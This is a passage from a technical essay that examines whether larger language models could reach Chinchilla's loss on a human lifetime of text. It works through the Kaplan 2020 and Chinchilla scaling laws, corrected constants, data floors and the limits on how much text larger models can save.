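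Patel thinks models do badly even on the marginal measure. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that a trained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. His evidence is the industry that sells training data to AI developers. For each skill, he writes, hundreds of experts write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria. There are even job listings for turning old files into polished Word documents. In reinforcement learning, where training reinforces a model's successful attempts at a task, the model may try a problem hundreds or thousands of times when a student would practice it once or twice.

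This shows that developers buy a lot of data for each skill, but not that they need all of it. They are paying for a model that reliably handles requests from millions of customers, while an employee has to handle only one office's documents. Wasting data also matters less to developers because they train a model once and use it everywhere, as Patel himself points out. A better test would have a trained model and an educated adult learn the same unfamiliar skill from the same materials, and count the examples each needs to reach the same level.

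Something close to this happens with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Gwern argues that in narrow comparisons like this, neural networks learn about as efficiently as people. He cites an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book, and another that compared the vision of newborn chicks with that of a network trained on views like those the chicks saw. He finds it puzzling that models learn so well from little data in these cases yet seem to need so much in pre-training, the general training on large amounts of text.

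In-context learning has two drawbacks as an answer to Patel. The model loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in its prompt, whereas a person who has learned a language keeps it. In-context learning also seems to require a lot of earlier training, and the models that learn new tasks efficiently today got that ability from far more reading than any person does. The BabyLM organizers tried giving contestants' tasks to small-data models as prompts and concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that an internal mechanism behind this ability forms after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model limited to a billion tokens could process that many by rereading, but repeated text may not have the same effect as new text.

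Model size can reduce the data needed for fine-tuning, and perhaps by much more than it reduces the data needed for pre-training. Gwern cites *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), in which Hernandez and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and then on Python code. They calculated how much extra Python a new model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. When there was little Python to learn from, the amount that the earlier training saved was proportional to

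N^0.38 × F^0.18

where N is the number of parameters and F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the savings by 2.4. Using a hundred times as much Python multiplies them by 2.3, so in this respect a tenfold increase in size is worth about a hundredfold increase in examples. For comparison, the same increase in size only halved the text needed in the earlier example of training from scratch to a loss of 3.0. But this is one pair of subjects, and the benefit depends on general training that used far more text than a human lifetime provides.

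Size should help reinforcement learning in a similar way. A model can't learn from success until it succeeds, so, as Patel notes, it needs some chance of finding the right answer from the start. If a larger model raises that chance from one in a thousand to one in ten, the first success takes about ten attempts on average instead of about a thousand. But larger models have usually been trained on more text as well, so the improvement may not come from size alone.

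### The target for the calculations

A test of marginal efficiency, or how few examples a model needs to learn its next skill, would come closest to measuring what impresses people about human learning. But such a test has no single scale, and scaling laws for pre-training do not predict its result. Loss on unseen text is more practical to match because it can be measured on one scale and predicted with a formula.

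The target from here on is the loss of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. Chinchilla answered about two thirds of the questions correctly on MMLU, the test of exam questions in English that Du and colleagues used, where guessing gets a quarter. This is a modest standard for AI, since today's best models are far more capable. DeepMind's scaling law puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.9 nats. Laws fitted to other text predict different losses, so each calculation must use the loss its own law predicts for a model of Chinchilla's size and training.

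Chinchilla's loss is a very hard target for a model trained on a human lifetime of words. Chinchilla's training text was 1,400 to 14,000 times as large, and some of its low loss comes from names, dates and phrases that a person would never encounter. No network can learn a fact that is missing from its text and can't be worked out from the rest, however many parameters it has. A well-read adult would miss the target too, since people are worse than GPT-2 small at predicting text. A model could therefore reason as well as a person without matching Chinchilla's loss. It could also match that loss and still be unable to learn a new job from a few weeks of practice.

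## Extending the first measurements of larger models

The claim that larger models need less text goes back to the 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, and surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still present it as a basic finding. Extending the 2020 measurements in a straight line gives an absurdly large model. But under the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the same experiments, no model would be large enough, because even an infinitely large network can learn only a limited amount from a fixed amount of text.

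### What the experiments measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of text from 20.3 million web pages linked to in Reddit posts that scored at least three points. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on the whole collection and recorded how the loss fell as each model processed more tokens. They also trained models on smaller pieces of the collection, down to about 22 million tokens.

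In the first set of runs, sample efficiency improved almost 100-fold between the smallest model and a very large one. A deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters usually ended within a few percent of each other, so the improvement seems to come from size rather than shape.

The effect also appears with data other than text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network on images, video and math problems. In every case, the larger models reached a given loss in fewer training steps.

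### Drawing a straight line

The simplest way to use the 100-fold figure is to assume that every tenfold increase in size cuts the text needed by the same factor. The models' sizes spanned about six tenfold increases, so that factor would be about 2.2.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on roughly 100,000 times as much text as a person learns from. If each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the text needed by a factor of 2.2, closing that gap takes 15 tenfold increases. The resulting model would have about 10²⁷ parameters, more than ten trillion times the number of connections in a human brain.

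The answer depends heavily on the range of model sizes behind the 100-fold figure, and six orders of magnitude is probably too wide. Two models can only be compared at a loss that both can reach. By the fitted formula, a model with 768 parameters never gets below about 6.9 nats, however much text it is trained on, while a model with a million parameters can reach about 4.0. If the improvement came over three orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in size cut the text needed by a factor of 4.6, and closing the gap would take only seven and a half more tenfold increases. The model would then have about 5 × 10¹⁹ parameters, still 500,000 times the number of connections in the brain.

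Neither number deserves much trust, because the savings don't come at a steady rate.

### Most of the savings come early

According to the formula that combines size and data, a model with 10 million parameters needs about 1.6 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.4 nats. A model with 100 million parameters needs 160 million tokens, a tenth as many. Increasing the size to 1 billion parameters reduces the requirement only to 141 million tokens, and an infinitely large model would still need 137 million.

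The first saving is so large because the smallest model is close to the limit of what it can learn. Even unlimited text would lower its loss only to 3.37 nats, so the last small improvements come very slowly. A model with some spare capacity avoids this slowdown, but once it has plenty, adding more makes little difference. A large improvement over a small model near its limit is therefore a poor guide to how much a further increase in size will help.

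Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which describes a model's progress during a single run in which every batch is new text:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The batch size that uses text efficiently depends on the loss, not on model size, so at a fixed loss, reducing the number of steps reduces the number of tokens in the same proportion.

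Suppose a developer starts with the model size that reaches a given loss with the least computation. Making that model ten times larger reduces the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 3.5. A second tenfold increase reduces it by a further factor of 1.7, and a third by a factor of 1.4. Making the original model a million times larger reduces it by a factor of about 14, and no increase in size can reduce it by more than a factor of about 23.

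Kaplan and colleagues warn against trusting this calculation for very large models, because these would need so few steps that they would still be in the erratic first phase of training, where the formula doesn't apply. The exact ceiling of 23 is therefore doubtful, but the true ceiling would have to be several thousand times higher to allow a 100,000-fold saving.

### The data floor

The formula that combines size and data puts a limit on what a model of any size can learn from a given text. As N grows toward infinity, the term for size shrinks to nothing, which leaves

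L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

This is the data floor, the lowest loss that the formula allows on D tokens of text. For 200 million tokens, the fraction is 270,000, and raising it to the power 0.095 gives a loss of about 3.3 nats. At that loss, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 1 in 27.

The table shows the losses that the formula predicts for models of several sizes.

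| Parameters | 200 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| 100 million | 3.34 | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| 1 billion | 3.29 | 2.86 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 3.28 | 2.82 | 1.99 |
| Infinite | 3.28 | 2.82 | 0 |

(The impossible zero appears because the formula has no term for irreducible loss, the part that no amount of size or text can remove. Kaplan and colleagues say that their trends must level off somewhere.)

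With unlimited text, each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 0.4 or 0.5 nats. With 200 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters is already within about 0.01 nats of the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach. By the same formula, a model with only 14 million parameters and unlimited text would predict as well as an infinitely large model that had read 200 million tokens.

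The floor ranges from 3.5 nats for 100 million tokens, the low end of the human budget, to 2.8 nats for a billion tokens, the high end. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated the formula's four constants together instead of fitting size and data separately. Those constants give nearly the same floor, 3.2 nats for 200 million tokens.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.74 nats on WebText2 for Chinchilla, whose loss is the target. An infinitely large model would need about 160 billion tokens to match it, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. With the other set of constants, the target is 1.69 nats and an infinitely large model would need 110 billion tokens.

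Making a model infinitely large therefore reduces the text it needs by a factor of 9 to 13, close to the tenfold reduction that Patel calculated from a different formula. But it would still need more than 100 times the largest human budget. If this formula holds, no model, however large, can reach Chinchilla's loss on a human lifetime of words.

### How much text a model needs to avoid a penalty

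Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how much text a model needs before a shortage of text stops hurting it. Two otherwise identical runs that start from different random numbers end with losses that differ by about 0.02 nats, so they treated a penalty of about that size as negligible. To stay within it, a model with N parameters needs at least

5,000 × N^0.74 tokens

A model eight times larger needs 8^0.74, or 4.7, times as much text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" rounds this to a rule of five times the data for eight times the parameters. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of WebText2.

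The rule looks discouraging when applied to human amounts of text. A model trained on 200 million tokens avoids the penalty only if it has fewer than about 1.7 million parameters, and a model trained on a billion tokens only if it has fewer than about 15 million.

But the rule measures each model against its own limit, so a larger model can end further above its limit and still predict better. On 200 million tokens, the table's 100-million-parameter model ends 18 percent above its limit and the 10-million-parameter model only 5 percent above, yet the larger model has the lower loss.

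### A contradiction that the authors found

The limit on learning from text caused a problem for another of Kaplan and colleagues' predictions. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. They predicted that the loss would fall in proportion to C^−0.050 if developers split their computation this way.

The data floor falls more slowly, as about C^−0.03, because it is proportional to D^−0.095 and D grows as C^0.27. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the two trends are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Past the crossing, a model would learn more from a single pass through its text than the floor allows after any number of passes. At least one of the trends must therefore break down at or before that point.

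They estimated that the lines cross at about

- 10⁴ petaflop-days of computation (a petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day),
- 10¹² parameters,
- 10¹² tokens, and
- a loss of 1.7 nats.

They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because a small change in an exponent moves the crossing a long way. Even rounding matters, since the exponents as published, with only two or three decimal places, put the crossing at about 10⁵ petaflop-days and 1.5 nats.

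In 2020, that point was several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, but developers have since reached it. At six operations per parameter per token, Chinchilla took about 6,800 petaflop-days to train, and V4-Pro took about 110,000, counting only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek didn't run into the contradiction because it used far more text than the 2020 advice called for. It trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, and the advice for that much compute was less than a trillion.

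The two formulas conflict in the same way at Chinchilla's loss of 1.74 nats. The formula for a single training run, combined with the rule for batch size, implies that an infinitely large model could reach that loss after about 15 billion tokens, while the floor implies it would need 160 billion. They can't both be right, but even the smaller figure is 15 times the upper end of the human budget.

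### What happens as models approach the floor

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing marks the point where models have extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language itself is.

Henighan and colleagues later offered a less drastic explanation, based on models trained on tiny images. They plotted each model's loss during its first pass through the data and compared it with the floor for the amount of data it had seen. The losses of small models stayed well above the floor, because one pass was not enough for them to learn everything they could from each image. Larger models had losses closer to the floor.

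This suggests why size improves sample efficiency and why the improvement has to end. A larger model learns more from an example the first time it sees it, so increasing size can substitute for extra passes over the data. Eventually, a model learns nearly everything available on the first pass, and its loss curve merges with the floor. After that, only more data can lower the loss. Henighan and colleagues call this a plausible hypothesis but say they aren't certain how the contradiction resolves.

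The researchers saw the same pattern in language models from the GPT-3 family, though less precisely. The floor came from the 2020 experiments, which used somewhat different text and gave each model half as much preceding text. They estimated that these differences could shift the loss by about 2 percent. Because loss changes slowly with data, a 2 percent error in the floor corresponds to an error of more than 20 percent in the number of tokens.

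Gwern interprets the crossing in much the same way. He argues that as a model grows, it approaches an ideal learner that gets everything it can from each example. After that, the amount it learns per token can't keep rising, so progress has to continue on a slower curve set by the supply of data. He suggests getting more from each token by having a small model screen the text and discard passages that are too easy to predict. The floor applies to ordinary samples of web text, and a carefully chosen billion tokens might have a lower one. This screening is tricky, though, because the hardest text to predict is often random noise.

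Under the 2022 revision of the recommended split, model size and text each grow as about C^0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the change to how the 2020 team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, and this mattered because its models were small. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, the embeddings add roughly 10 million more.

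The revision nearly removes the contradiction. If text grows as C^0.50, the floor falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the predicted loss. But the floor falls only if developers keep adding text, so it stays constant when the text is fixed at a human lifetime of words.

### How much to trust the floor

Estimating the floor requires no extrapolation in the amount of text, because the human budget is well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. It does require extrapolation in model size. They measured the effect of data mainly with a single model of about 700 million parameters, trained on pieces of WebText2 of different sizes. They then chose a formula in which loss approaches that measured trend as model size grows toward infinity. The idea that far larger models would do no better is partly an assumption built into the formula, but it is supported by runs with smaller models,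 in which adding parameters stopped helping when text was scarce.

Their results are also weakest for small datasets. The formula fitted poorly at 22 million tokens, where one pass through the text took only about 40 training steps. At 200 million tokens, a pass takes about 380 steps, still far fewer than the 250,000 in a standard run.

The training method matters even more. To limit memorization, Kaplan and colleagues used only dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. They set it to 10 percent whatever the model's size or the amount of text. They caution that better methods could change their results "quantitatively or qualitatively," and say they have no theory of how loss should depend on data when the model is very large.

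Small changes in loss correspond to large changes in data, so better training could greatly reduce the amount of text needed. Lowering the floor by 1 percent has the same effect as adding about 11 percent more text, and halving it would have the same effect as using about 1,500 times as much text. A better method would have to lower the floor by nearly 40 percent, from 2.8 to about 1.7 nats, to match Chinchilla's loss after training on a billion tokens. With 200 million tokens, the floor would have to fall by 47 percent.

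Recent work supports the general shape of the 2020 formula, in which the benefit of size depends on the amount of text. The Chinchilla formula that replaced it adds a term for size to a term for data, so a given increase in size lowers the loss by the same amount however little text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Skaling* on two large sets of training runs and found that increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

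They propose a formula that combines features of both:

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α, β and k are constants fitted to the runs. Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula, and any other value makes size and data interact, as they did in the 2020 version. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to their smaller runs and used them to predict the larger ones. For runs with more parameters than any used in the fit, the average error was 0.39 percent with the new formula and 0.83 percent with the Chinchilla formula. For three runs that were larger in both size and data, the errors were 0.70 and 5.17 percent, respectively.

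The new formula also sets a minimum loss for a given amount of data, since even an infinitely large model would have a loss of (B / D^β)^k + E. The largest model in the paper's own runs had only 10.8 billion parameters, so the formula's accuracy for far larger ones is unknown. But because size and data interact, extra parameters help less than the Chinchilla formula predicts when text is scarce, as it would be for a huge model trained on a human lifetime of words.

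## Solving for model size with the Chinchilla equation

The Chinchilla equation, which replaced the 2020 formula, treats a shortage of parameters and a shortage of text as two separate sources of error. This makes it easy to calculate how much text a model of any size would need. Again, no model is large enough to learn from a human lifetime of words, because making a compute-optimal model infinitely large reduces the text it needs to reach the same error by a factor of only seven or eight.

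### How DeepMind fitted the equation

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on what they describe as 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted

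L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann et al. equate with the unpredictability of natural text. The size term, A / N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The data term, B / D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters reduce the size term by 55 percent.

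To find the five constants, the researchers searched for the values that brought predicted losses closest to measured ones, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. Because such a search can end at a poor solution, they ran it from many starting points and kept the best result.

They also estimated the best division of computation between parameters and text in two ways that didn't need the equation. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Models that were too small for their budget did badly, as did models so large that little computation was left for text, and the best size lay in between. All three methods led to roughly the same advice, which was to increase parameters and text in equal proportion.

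DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test the new advice, the team used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

### Why the advice changed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, which made shorter runs look worse than they should have. After 10 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate had barely started to fall, so the loss was higher than it would have been with a 10-billion-token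 schedule.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounts for little of the difference. They began by imitating the 2020 setup on a large collection of web text. The best model size grew as C^0.84, where C is the amount of computation. They then corrected one thing at a time:

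- Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which the 2020 team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- Shortening the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero, lowered it to 0.60. The 2020 warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models should have finished training before it ended.
- Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, lowered it only to 0.57.
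- Tuning the learning rate, batch size and one other setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla result. This last experiment kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so a falling schedule can't be essential.

The shorter warmup and better tuning lowered the loss a lot in small runs and only slightly in large ones. A run on a human lifetime of words would be short, so using settings from ordinary training could lead us to underestimate how useful the text is.

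### The corrected constants

The equation's published constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have DeepMind's data when they tried to repeat the fit for *Chinchilla Scaling*, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and computation, and its color gave the loss. The published equation fitted these points badly.

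Much of the misfit came from rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but its source file has 0.2849, and the difference inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, DeepMind's search stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The original researchers confirmed this.

With the unrounded values, the original equation is

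L = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

and the corrected one is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should have about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, following its other two methods. The correction removes this inconsistency, because the corrected constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and also found that the practical advice holds up. By then, other researchers had used the faulty constants in their own work. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* page lists a study of the cost of running models, one of their carbon footprint, and a popular essay on running out of training data.

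### How much text each model size needs

To find the text a model needs to reach a given loss L, subtract E and the size term from L. What remains is the largest data term the model can afford. Solving for D gives

D(N) = [B / (L − E − A / N^α)]^(1/β)

This is an iso-loss curve, meaning that every combination of size and text on it has the same loss. As N grows, the size term shrinks toward zero, so the denominator rises toward L − E without ever reaching it. The amount of text therefore stays above

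D_min = [B / (L − E)]^(1/β)

for every N. No increase in size gets around this limit, because the data term doesn't contain N.

The target is Chinchilla's loss, which is 1.97 nats according to the corrected equation. Of that, 1.82 is irreducible, 0.08 comes from the size term and 0.08 from the data term. The table shows how much text a model of a different size would need to reach the same loss.

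| Parameters | Tokens needed | Saving compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | None (needs 12 times as much) |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 390 billion | 3.6-fold |
| 7 trillion | 250 billion | 5.5-fold |
| 70 trillion | 210 billion | 6.5-fold |
| Infinite | 190 billion | 7.4-fold |

The curve also has a minimum model size, about 11 billion parameters, below which no amount of text would be enough to reach this loss. Just above that size, a small increase in parameters greatly reduces the text required. Past Chinchilla's size the reduction is much smaller, and going from 70 trillion parameters to infinitely many reduces the requirement by only about an eighth.

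### The largest saving from a compute-optimal start

Chinchilla's 7.4-fold saving is close to a general maximum that applies to every compute-optimal model. To derive it, suppose a developer makes a model 1 percent larger and trains it on 1 percent less text, which leaves the amount of computation unchanged. The size term falls by about α percent of its value, and the data term rises by about β percent of its value. If the model was already compute-optimal, the two changes must cancel, so

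α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they make up the reducible loss:

L − E = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

Putting this into the formula for D_min gives

D / D_min = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, the largest saving is 8.5-fold. With the corrected ones, it is 7.1-fold.

In the corrected equation, the size and data terms are nearly equal for a compute-optimal model. Making the model infinitely large would remove the size term, so the data term could roughly double without raising the total loss. Because the data term grows slowly as text is removed, the developer could discard at most about 85 percent of the text.

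The maximum doesn't depend on N, D or the constants A, B and E, so it is the same for a compute-optimal model with 50 million parameters as for one with a trillion. A developer who wants to use less text therefore can't change it by starting from a bigger compute-optimal model.

This is where Patel gets the "factor of ~10" in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He uses the original constants, for which the exact figure is 8.5. He says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true of the corrected ones.

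In 2022, soon after DeepMind published the equation, a commenter on an online forum took the same limit and calculated that about a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss would disappear if the number of parameters grew without bound. With the corrected constants, it would be about half. The commenter also warned that the equation had been fitted to a limited range and wasn't valid when one variable went to infinity.

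### The limit for a human lifetime of words

In this equation, the data floor for a human budget is E + B / D^β. The last column of the table shows the compute-optimal model with the same loss under the corrected equation.

| Training text | Floor, original constants | Floor, corrected constants | Equivalent compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 3.9 | 4.3 | 26 million parameters, 0.7 billion tokens |
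| 200 million tokens | 3.5 | 3.7 | 55 million parameters, 1.4 billion tokens |
| 1 billion tokens | 2.8 | 2.9 | 300 million parameters, 7.1 billion tokens |

An infinitely large model trained on Patel's 200 million tokens would thus do no better than a model with 55 million parameters trained on seven times as much text. The 55-million-parameter model is less than half the size of GPT-2 small and smaller than any model DeepMind trained for the fit. Even with a billion tokens, the infinite model would only match one that fits easily on a phone.

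Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats, calculated with the corrected constants, is far below all of these floors. Matching it would take at least 190 billion tokens, which is 190 times the largest human budget and 1,900 times the smallest. With the original constants, the loss is 1.92 and the minimum is 270 billion tokens. Under the 2020 formula, the minimum was 110 billion to 160 billion. These limits are within a factor of about 2.5 of each other, even though the two laboratories behind them used different text and disagreed about how to train models.

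The conclusion is the same for an easier target, GPT-3, which Hoffmann and colleagues list as having 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. (Comparisons with children often use 500 billion, which is the size of the collection from which OpenAI drew the text.) The corrected equation gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.01 nats, and even an infinitely large model would need about 110 billion tokens to match that.

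### Starting from an overtrained model

Even an infinitely large model would need more than a third of GPT-3's training text to match its loss, because GPT-3 was already very large for the amount of text it had. Increasing model size can reduce the text needed by much more when the original model is overtrained, meaning it had so much text for its size that nearly all of its reducible loss comes from having too few parameters.

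Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest of Meta's original Llama 3 models. The corrected equation puts its loss at 2.02 nats, slightly worse than GPT-3's despite fifty times as much text. The size term accounts for 0.17 nats of that and the data term for only 0.03. An infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 90 billion tokens, a saving of almost 170-fold. (The original constants give 190 billion tokens and a saving of 78-fold.)

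Most of this saving comes from making the model about four times as large, which cuts the text 23-fold. That larger model would be compute-optimal for the same loss, with about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens. Increasing its size from there to infinity would cut the text by the remaining factor of seven.

Part of the gap between models and people therefore exists because developers choose to overtrain small models. Wilcox and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 and a child imply a ratio of 150,000. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with an infinitely large one would lower the ratio to about 900. Patel's tenfold limit is correct for a compute-optimal model but too strict for many of the models people use.

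The equation is harder to apply to V4-Pro, because DeepMind fitted it to models that use all their parameters for every token, and V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. If only the active parameters count, V4-Pro is heavily overtrained, and an infinitely large model could match it with about 430 billion tokens instead of 32 trillion. If all of them count, V4-Pro is close to compute-optimal, and an infinitely large model would need about 4 trillion tokens to match it. The right number is probably somewhere in between, but even 430 billion is hundreds of times more than a person hears and reads in a lifetime.

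### How far the answer depends on the exponents

The maximum saving depends only on the exponents α and β, so one way to test it is to find which exponents would allow a human-sized budget of a billion tokens. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens, so the saving would have to be 1,400-fold.

Changing β alone can't produce a 1,400-fold saving. For a given α, the expression (1 + β/α)^(1/β) grows as β shrinks, but it never exceeds e^(1/α), where e is about 2.718. With the corrected α of 0.348, that limit is about 18. A 1,400-fold saving would require an α below 0.14, even with the most favorable β. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate α's standard error at 0.02, so their fit rules out a value that low.

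Fits to other data give different exponents. Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to two sets of training runs. One was the Chinchilla equation, and the other was their own formula, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k. The Farseer set, from another research group, has 404 runs with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters. Videau and colleagues' own set, SK-Grid, has 134 runs, including some on as few as 316 million tokens, which is well inside the human range.

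The coupled formula gives the same expression for the maximum saving as the Chinchilla equation, (1 + β/α)^(1/β), but with different fitted exponents. The expression is the same because, for any value of k, fixing the loss also fixes the sum inside the brackets, and the condition for a compute-optimal model doesn't change.

| Fit | α | β | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 |
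| Chinchilla runs, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Farseer runs, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Farseer runs, coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| SK-Grid runs, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| SK-Grid runs, coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

The savings range from about 3-fold to 14-fold. The choice between adding the terms and coupling them changes the SK-Grid result by a factor of three. The evidence favors coupling, which makes the maximum smaller in both sets of runs.

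A formula could avoid the limit if model size changed how fast a model learns from text. If β rose steadily with N, the data term of a big enough model would fall very quickly as text increased, and the minimum amount of text needed might no longer exceed the human budget. This is plausible, since the researchers who produced the Farseer runs proposed a nine-constant law in which both B and β depend on N. Videau and colleagues found that law less accurate than their own six-constant formula in most tests, though they add that it is harder to fit. They didn't examine what the law implies for an infinitely large model.

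### Extrapolating beyond the measured runs

A model with a trillion parameters trained on a billion tokens would have 0.001 tokens per parameter. The runs closest to that ratio in DeepMind's data are five that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main fit. Each used about 10¹⁹ operations and had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, that implies at least 2 billion parameters and at most about 800 million tokens, a human-scale amount of text.

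The five runs had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of models trained with similar amounts of computation, and worse than the equation predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues don't know why. When they put the runs back into the fit, the floor for 200 million tokens rises from 3.7 to 4.1 nats and the maximum saving falls to 6.4-fold, but the estimate of B becomes almost meaningless, with a standard error five times its value. If the runs are typical, ordinary training makes very large models less efficient on little text than the equation predicts. But something may have been wrong with their settings, in which case they aren't evidence about the effect of size.

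The target involves a long extrapolation too. Chinchilla took nearly 200 times as much computation as the largest of the nine budgets DeepMind used to compare model sizes. To study how much predictions can vary at such distances, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the equation to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and three other datasets in the standard way, then looked for different constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest measured run, these fits' highest and lowest estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

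Some of that disagreement comes from imperfect searches, the same kind of problem that spoiled DeepMind's fit. But Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial dataset on which two fits differed 75-fold even though both were within 1 percent of the best possible. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, training setup and fitting method can all lead to significantly different conclusions.

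The requirement of 190 billion tokens could therefore be wrong by a lot. Mlodozeniec and Frei's comparison holds tokens per parameter constant, so computation grows as the square of the amount of text. Their 14- to 146-fold range in computation corresponds to a disagreement of about 4- to 12-fold in tokens. Dividing 190 billion by 12 gives 16 billion, which is still 16 times the largest human budget. This is only a rough guide, because they compared models with 20 tokens per parameter, and a huge model trained on little text would have far fewer.

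Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that the models in all the runs behind the equation saw less than one full epoch of text. This restriction matters more for people than it did for Chinchilla. D counts both the tokens a model processed and the unique tokens available to it, so the data term combines the harm from too few training steps with the harm from too little text, and the equation can't separate them. A model limited to a billion unique tokens could make dozens of passes over them, which would supply the missing steps and might lower the loss well below a floor that assumes a single pass. Gwern's proposal for a different way of training very large networks also falls outside the fitted data.

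## Testing the prediction with large models and little data

Gwern argues that a training method designed to save text could let a large model learn from much less of it than the Chinchilla equation predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, so they had no reason to look for training settings that save text. They used an older network design, ordinary web text and settings chosen mostly by rule of thumb. In his view, extrapolating from those runs gives only a loose lower bound on what networks could achieve. He points out that researchers have already improved sample efficiency about tenfold with repeated passes over the same text, heavier weight decay and ensembles (several separately trained models whose predictions are averaged).

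Several groups have now tested such methods on 100 million to a few billion tokens, roughly what a person hears and reads. Their results support Gwern's view on the value of better training. They also suggest that once the training is good, making a model larger than a few billion parameters barely reduces the amount of text it needs.

### Curing overfitting on 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest had seven parameters per token, about 140 times Chinchilla's compute-optimal ratio of roughly one parameter for every 20 tokens.

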